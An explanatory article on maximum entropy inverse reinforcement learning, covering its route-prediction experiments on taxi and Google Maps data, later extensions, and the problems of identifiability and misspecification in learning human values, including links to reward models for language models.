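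The table has two rows for the action-based model because its most probable route may differ from its highest-reward route. Predicting the highest-reward route removes label bias from the prediction, though not from the learned weights. This improved the distance matched by only 0.44 percentage points, so label bias in the final prediction did little harm here.

The difference in log probability looks more impressive. If the logarithms are natural, MaxEnt IRL gave a typical trip about 2.9 times as much probability as the action-based model did. According to the text, this column covers the training set, but according to the caption, it covers withheld paths. The discrepancy probably matters little, because a model with 22 features has limited room to overfit 1,850 trips. The restricted class of paths is a more serious concern. A model that spreads its probability over fewer routes can give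 each of them more, and it is unclear from the paper whether the action-based model was restricted in the same way. If it wasn't, part of the advantage comes from the restriction rather than from the maximum entropy principle.

### Guessing the destination

A distribution over routes can also help to predict where a driver is going. Suppose a driver has gone from A to B and the destination is unknown. By Bayes' theorem,

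P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination)

where each Z sums the exponentiated rewards of all routes between the two points. The ratio is high if the drive so far has brought the driver closer to that destination. The reward of the part already driven is the same for every destination, so it drops out.

In a simple example, each mile halves a route's exponentiated reward, and only the shortest route to each place counts. One possible destination is four miles west of A, and the other is four miles east. After the driver goes one mile west, the western destination is three miles away and the eastern one is five, so the ratios are 2 and 1/2. If the two destinations were equally likely at first, the western one now has a probability of 80 per cent. If the driver goes to the eastern one three times as often, that probability is only 57 per cent,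 rising to 84 per cent after another mile west.

The team tested this on trips that ended at one of five places around the city, using the training data to estimate how common each destination was. In one example, a taxi's westward route made the three eastern destinations very unlikely, and the choice between the other two depended mainly on how common they were. The team plotted accuracy against the fraction of the route observed, up to 40 per cent, but didn't compare it with any other method's. Choosing among five known places is also much easier than finding a destination anywhere in a city. The team expected information such as the time of day to improve the predictions for most drivers.

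### Porto: the printed algorithm on another city

Snoswell and colleagues ran a similar test with taxi data from Porto, Portugal. After filtering, they had 19,359 trips on a network of 292,604 road segments, and they trained on 70 per cent of the trips. Their 14 features covered distance by road type, speed limit, number of lanes and whether the road had a toll, with no features for turns.

The algorithm as printed in the 2008 paper did much worse than always picking the shortest route, both on the distance matched and on how close the predicted route's feature counts came to the real ones. A model with random weights also did much worse than always picking the shortest route. The exact algorithm did best on both measures.

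The swapped indices in the forward step are a plausible cause of the failure, because Snoswell's group used that step as printed when proving that the algorithm is inexact. The mismatch over random outcomes can't be the cause, since Porto's roads are as deterministic as Pittsburgh's. Snoswell's group didn't test the 2010 correction by Ziebart's group on the Porto data, but they did test it on a simulated 16-state problem with random outcomes, where it was nearly as bad as the original. The value lost by following the learned reward was 634 for the 2008 algorithm, 597 for the corrected one and 55 for the exact one. The Porto result is good evidence against using the printed algorithm, but it doesn't undermine the Pittsburgh results, which came from a different fitting procedure and a different set of features.

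### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues ran the largest test of these methods in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). They used 110 million training trips on a road network of 200 million states, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route. They first compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Manchester. The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

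The results below are for driving. The linear reward resembles the one in the 2008 paper. The large reward combines a neural network with a separate adjustment for every road segment.

| Method | Exact match, linear reward | Log-likelihood, linear reward | Exact match, large reward | Log-likelihood, large reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route with penalties | 42.74% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Maximum margin planning | 42.44% | n/a | 46.82% | n/a |
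| Action-based | 45.24% | −3.93 | 49.88% | −2.97 |
| MaxEnt IRL | 45.21% | −4.44 | 50.07% | −2.89 |
| Hybrid | 45.52% | −3.93 | 50.30% | −2.88 |

With a linear reward, MaxEnt IRL and the action-based model are nearly tied on exact matches, and the action-based model has the better likelihood. This reverses the Pittsburgh result. With the large reward, MaxEnt IRL is slightly ahead for driving, but the action-based model leads by 55.46 to 54.90 per cent for mopeds and scooters. The choice of reward changes either model's result by almost five percentage points, much more than the choice of model does.

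Part of the explanation may be that MaxEnt IRL is harder to train. Barnes and colleagues saw large jumps in its loss when rewards came close to zero, and proved when this happens. It depends on the matrix of exponentiated rewards for moving between roads, excluding the destination. Z is finite if its largest eigenvalue is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1. In the earlier example of an infinite Z, the eigenvalue is 2 × 0.61, or about 1.21. The action-based model and maximum margin planning do not have this problem because they look only for the best route.

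The hybrid method, receding horizon inverse planning, includes the three older methods as special cases. It considers every way a driver could go over the next H steps and assumes the driver takes the best route from there. Setting H to 0 gives maximum margin planning (with the margin built into the reward), 1 gives the action-based model, and infinity gives MaxEnt IRL. In the three-route example, the hybrid gives each route a probability of one third if the later split lies within the horizon, and otherwise gives 50, 25 and 25 per cent. A horizon of ten steps gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than MaxEnt IRL. "Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps" suggests that people may plan in a similar way, comparing nearby options in detail and approximating the rest. This is possible, but the hybrid's lead over the next-best method was only about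 0.2 points, with p-values of 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers.

The final system raised the rate of exact matches, relative to the baseline with penalties, by 15.9 per cent for driving and 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers. The driving rate rose from about 43 to 50 per cent worldwide, and the two-wheeler rate rose from 45 to 56 per cent in the nine areas. Most of the improvement comes from the large reward, since the hybrid with a linear reward beat the driving baseline by only 6.5 per cent.

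The large reward has 360 million parameters, and some of them correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a usable road as private because it had a gate, and the model learned a large positive reward for that segment to cancel the error. This reward improves the route but doesn't reflect a preference for gates. The trips also came from people who were using Google's navigation, so, as Tran and colleagues point out, the platform helped select the routes that the model learned from.

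Barnes and colleagues also considered re-ranking about five candidate routes, which they describe as the approach of the 2008 paper. They rejected it because the route a driver took is often missing from such a short list.

### Route models since then

Recent work has mostly replaced the linear reward with neural networks. Zhao and Liang trained one on taxi trips in part of Shanghai and let the reward depend on the destination and other circumstances of the trip. It predicted routes better than conventional route-choice models and the other imitation methods they tried, including for destinations absent from the training data. The road network was small, with 712 links, and about 80 per cent of trips shorter than 15 links followed the shortest path, which left little room for any model to improve on shortest-path predictions.

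*A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) notes that sequence models have also improved accuracy by using longer-range patterns in a trip. However, most learned models produce route probabilities, turn-by-turn policies or hidden rewards, rather than estimates of how undesirable each road seems to a driver. Tran and colleagues, whose review covers work up to August 2026, found much less evidence on how well these models predict responses to real changes, such as a new toll or a closed road, or transfer from one network to another. A reward that captured what drivers care about should do well on both tests, but one that only fitted the habits and map errors of one city could fail them and still predict withheld trips well.

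## How the paper was received, and its use for learning human values

In 2024 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave the paper its Classic Paper Award for the most influential work from the 2008 conference. In March 2026 Paper Digest, a literature-tracking company, also ranked it first for that year. In 2022 Gleave and Toyer called the method's successor, maximum causal entropy, the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. Rankless' *Brian D. Ziebart*, a 2026 profile based on the OpenAlex index, lists about 5,000 citations across 94 of his papers, so the 2008 paper can have no more than that in this index. Robot learning is first on the profile's list of topics in which his work is often cited.

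### What was new in 2008

The award citation credits the paper with "introducing entropy regularization to Reinforcement Learning" and thereby improving forecasting, imitation learning, decision making and human-AI alignment. Entropy regularisation usually means giving an agent a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. Ronald Williams and Jing Peng had already used such a bonus in 1991 to stop a learner from settling on one action too early.

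Economists had the same mathematics even earlier. In 1987 John Rust modelled how the maintenance manager of a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. He added a random shock to the value of each option, as recursive logit later did. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many random quantities, the manager's choices obey the soft Bellman equations. Rust's model therefore doesn't contain the mistake in Equation 4 of the 2008 paper.

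*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) concludes that the two traditions arrive at the same mathematical object from different motivations. Researchers took a long time to connect the two. As late as 2021, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* described links between maximum causal entropy and three economic estimation methods as previously unknown.

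Bert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov had also published similar models in control theory, in 2005 and 2006, in which an agent incurs a cost for pushing a system away from its natural behaviour. In Todorov's version, the exponentiated values satisfy a linear equation of the same form as the backward pass of Algorithm 1. But Kappen and Todorov computed behaviour from known costs, whereas Ziebart's group inferred rewards from observed behaviour.

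The 2008 paper's contribution was to combine feature matching with Jaynes's principle. This gave IRL a probability for every path while keeping Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, and the taxi experiment showed that it worked on a real road network. Interactive AI Magazine, an AAAI publication, describes the achievement more accurately as a probabilistic approach based on maximum entropy. The award citation's claim about influence has some support, since later entropy-regularised learning methods, such as soft actor-critic (2018), cite the paper.

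### Bigger rewards and bigger worlds

The original algorithm works only when the reward is linear in hand-picked features and there are few enough states to sweep through. Markus Wulfmeier, Peter Ondruska and Ingmar Posner removed the first limit in 2015 by replacing θᵀf with a neural network. Training still computes the difference between demonstrated and predicted visits to each state, but then passes it back through the network. The network can learn that two features matter only in combination. However, the log-likelihood is no longer concave, so training can stop at a local optimum.

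In 2016, Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel published guided cost learning, which replaced the sweep with sampling to estimate Z. The method draws paths from a policy, divides each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of drawing it, and averages the results. This made the approach practical for robot arms, whose positions vary continuously.

In the earlier network with roads A, B and C, the three routes have exponentiated rewards of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, which sum to 7/16. If we draw the routes with equal probability, dividing each exponentiated reward by its route's probability gives estimates of 3/4, 3/8 and 3/16. These average to 7/16, but the average of a few draws could be far off. If we draw the routes with their maximum entropy probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, every estimate is exactly 7/16. Guided cost learning therefore alternates between updating the reward and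 training the sampling policy to imitate the current maximum entropy distribution.

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (2016) trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's actions from the learner's, and trains the learner to make that harder. If the learner succeeds completely, the classifier does no better than chance, so the method produces a good policy but no useful reward. In 2017, Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Levine redesigned the classifier so that one part of it could serve as a reward. But recovering the true reward this way requires strong conditions, such as deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state.

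Researchers still use the original formula in new methods. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, applied it to a mixture of agents with different preferences. They simulated ten paths by an agent that liked grass and ten by one that liked rocks, on a six-by-six grid where neither could enter water. Given the 20 paths without labels, their algorithm alternated between estimating which agent had produced each path and fitting separate weights to each group. It also searched for forbidden squares.

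The algorithm found the water, but it also marked some harmless squares that neither agent had visited. Forbidding an unvisited square removes paths from Z without removing any demonstration, so it can never make the data less probable. Only a threshold on the improvement stops the algorithm from forbidding every such square. The same problem would arise with people, who may avoid something because it is wrong or because it doesn't interest them.

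### From drivers to human values

The 2008 paper is about drivers and does not mention AI safety. The link to AI safety came later, largely through Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley. They extended Abbeel and Ng's point about driving, reasoning that if people can't write down everything they care about, a machine might learn it from what they do.

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI Safety Grant Program supported a project to develop a cooperative version of IRL for this purpose. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Abbeel and Russell published one in 2016, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. The person therefore has a reason to choose actions that teach the machine, even if other actions would be better in isolation. According to the project's summary, it is also a mistake to read too much into behaviour, since our failure to cure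 cancer so far doesn't show that we don't care about it.

Ziebart received a grant under the same programme, listed on the University of Illinois Chicago's *Brian Ziebart* page as "Towards Safer Inductive Learning". It addressed a different safety problem. In *How AI Handles Uncertainty*, Davey (2018) reports Ziebart's concern that statistical models stay confident when new data look nothing like their training data. For example, an image detector trained on daytime pictures may make confident mistakes at night. Ziebart's approach prepares for the worst case consistent with past observations, much like the guarantee behind maximum causal entropy. The interview does not discuss learning human values.

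In a 2022 column excerpted by the Santa Fe Institute, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that notions such as kindness are far more complex and context-dependent than anything learned with IRL up to then. Her objection is mainly about the available features, since a method can give weight to kindness only if it can represent it. Even with perfect features, two further problems remain.

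### One pattern of behaviour, many rewards

The first problem is identifiability. Cao and colleagues described exactly which rewards are compatible with a given policy when the agent follows the soft Bellman equations. Choose any number v for each state. With γ as the discount factor, the reward

r(state, action) = ln P(action | state) + v(state) − γ × average v(next state)

then produces the observed policy, and v becomes the agent's value function. There is one free number per state, and no amount of data from the same environment can determine these numbers.

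The freedom matters as soon as something changes. In the network with roads A, B and C, 71 per cent of drivers at A turn into B. Suppose the city builds a ramp that takes everyone who makes this turn straight to the goal. The three rewards below all explain the original traffic perfectly, but they predict different responses to the ramp. (The map has no discounting, so γ is 1.)

| Reward | Share making the turn before | Predicted share after |
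|---|---|---|
| −0.69 per mile | 71% | 80% |
| Log probability of each turn | 71% | 71% |
| Zero for turning into C and for leaving C, with the rest adjusted to fit | 71% | 33% |

Under the second reward, drivers like the turn for its own sake, so they don't care that it now leads somewhere better. Under the third, much of the old route's appeal came from the road between B and the goal, which the ramp bypasses. MaxEnt IRL with miles as its only feature would recover the first reward, but only because the modeller ruled out the others in advance.

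One remedy is to observe the same people in different environments. Traffic counts after the ramp opened would eliminate at least two of the three rewards. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behavior in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. The reward must stay the same across these settings, which is plausible for a dislike of long drives but less so for values that depend on the situation.

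Economists more often use normalisation, which means fixing part of the reward by assumption. Rust set the reward of one action to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this by fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state, and proves that only one reward then fits the policy. The method first estimates the policy and then solves a linear equation for the reward. This works well if we know the fixed part, for example because doing nothing has zero reward. The third reward in the table shows what can happen if we don't, since it comes from setting the rewards of the wrong actions to zero.

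Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a least-squares criterion to choose one of the compatible rewards. They prove bounds on the error in estimating it from a finite sample, but they say clearly that the chosen reward is a representative and not necessarily the true one. The recent statistical work has therefore made it easier to estimate a reward once we have decided which one to look for.

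For some purposes, the choice among compatible rewards doesn't matter. Any of them gives the correct difference in value between two policies, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. A machine that helps people in new situations can't rely on those conditions holding.

### When people don't choose as the model assumes

Under MaxEnt IRL's exponential model of choice, people's mistakes are random, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones, but real mistakes are often systematic. *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, gives the example of people who say they want healthy food when they are relaxed but don't always act accordingly.

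Suppose a snack is worth +1 tonight and −2 tomorrow, for a total of −1, and a healthy meal is worth zero. The meal is the better choice overall. But the person gives tomorrow only 40 per cent of its proper weight, so the snack seems worth 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, and the person chooses it 55 per cent of the time. Fitting a model in which the person weighs both days equally gives the snack a total reward of +0.2, and an assistant that maximised this reward would serve the snack every night.

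Other errors do not reverse the inferred preference. If the person weighs both days correctly but chooses twice as carelessly as the model assumes, the inferred total is −0.5. Its size is wrong, but the healthy meal still ranks higher.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this distinction into a general theory. They study what reward a learner infers from unlimited data when the person doesn't follow the model of behaviour it assumes. Their strict standard requires the learned reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true one, while a weaker standard requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies. Under either standard, a learner with the wrong model still infers an acceptable reward only if the person behaves as that model would predict for a reward equivalent to the true one. Carelessness meets this condition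 because it has the same effect as shrinking all the rewards, but the bias towards tonight's pleasure does not, because it changes which meal is best.

These standards are all-or-nothing, so a reward that gets one minor comparison wrong fails the strict standard just as a completely reversed reward does. The theory therefore doesn't show that every realistic error is serious, though it does show that more data won't fix some kinds of error.

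A good fit also doesn't show that the model of behaviour is right. If the reward can be any function of state and action, some reward will explain any policy that gives every action a positive probability. Observing people in several situations helps here too. If the person chooses tomorrow's meal today, both effects of the snack lie in the future. The snack then feels like 0.4 × (1 − 2) = −0.4, and the person picks it only 40 per cent of the time. No single total reward explains both 55 and 40 per cent, so the model must be wrong.

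We still have to decide which choice reflects what the person values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't tell from behaviour, even if we prefer simple explanations. In the three-route example from the beginning, a weight of −0.83 on turns, with drivers who favour better routes, predicts the same traffic as +0.83 with drivers who favour worse ones. The second explanation is absurd, but it is hardly more complicated than the first. We reject it because we already believe that people mostly try to get what they want.

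This argument doesn't make value learning impossible, because we know a lot about people before we observe their choices. In 2015, Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built biases like the one in the snack example into the model, and other researchers have tried to learn the model of behaviour from data. People can also say that they wish they ate fewer snacks. But each approach relies on assumptions about which choices and statements to trust, and those assumptions can be wrong too.

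### What language models share with the method

Developers of language models often learn a reward from comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual model of this choice, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

This is the 2008 paper's formula with only two paths. Under it, a response whose reward is one unit higher than the other's is preferred about 73 per cent of the time. A developer can fit the reward by maximum likelihood, as in MaxEnt IRL.

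The second similarity appears when the developer trains the language model on the learned reward. A common objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The best policy for this objective is

P(response) = P_start(response) × exp(r(response)/β) / Z

Snoswell and colleagues derived the same form for MaxEnt IRL, with the environment's path probabilities in place of the starting model. When a language model writes without outside tools, each new word only extends the text, so outcomes are certain and the problem with Equation 4 does not arise.

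The formula is the same, but the evidence is different. A demonstration shows only the path a person took, so the modeller has to assume what the alternatives were, whereas a comparison shows both options. Comparing two responses also cancels Z, the sum over all possible responses, so it doesn't have to be computed. The closest equivalent of learning from demonstrations is training a model to reproduce answers people have written, but this usually doesn't infer a reward.

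The exponential in MaxEnt IRL describes how people act, while the one in the comparison model describes how they judge. The developer chooses the KL penalty in training to control how far the model moves from its starting point, so the penalty isn't a hypothesis about people.

Both problems also arise with comparisons. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so comparisons within prompts can't show whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the best answer to another. Comparisons can also contain systematic errors. If the people comparing responses treat a confident tone as one extra unit of reward, a confident response that is really half a unit worse will win about 62 per cent of the time. The fitted reward will then favour the worse response, and further comparisons by the same people will make the estimate more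 precise without correcting the error.
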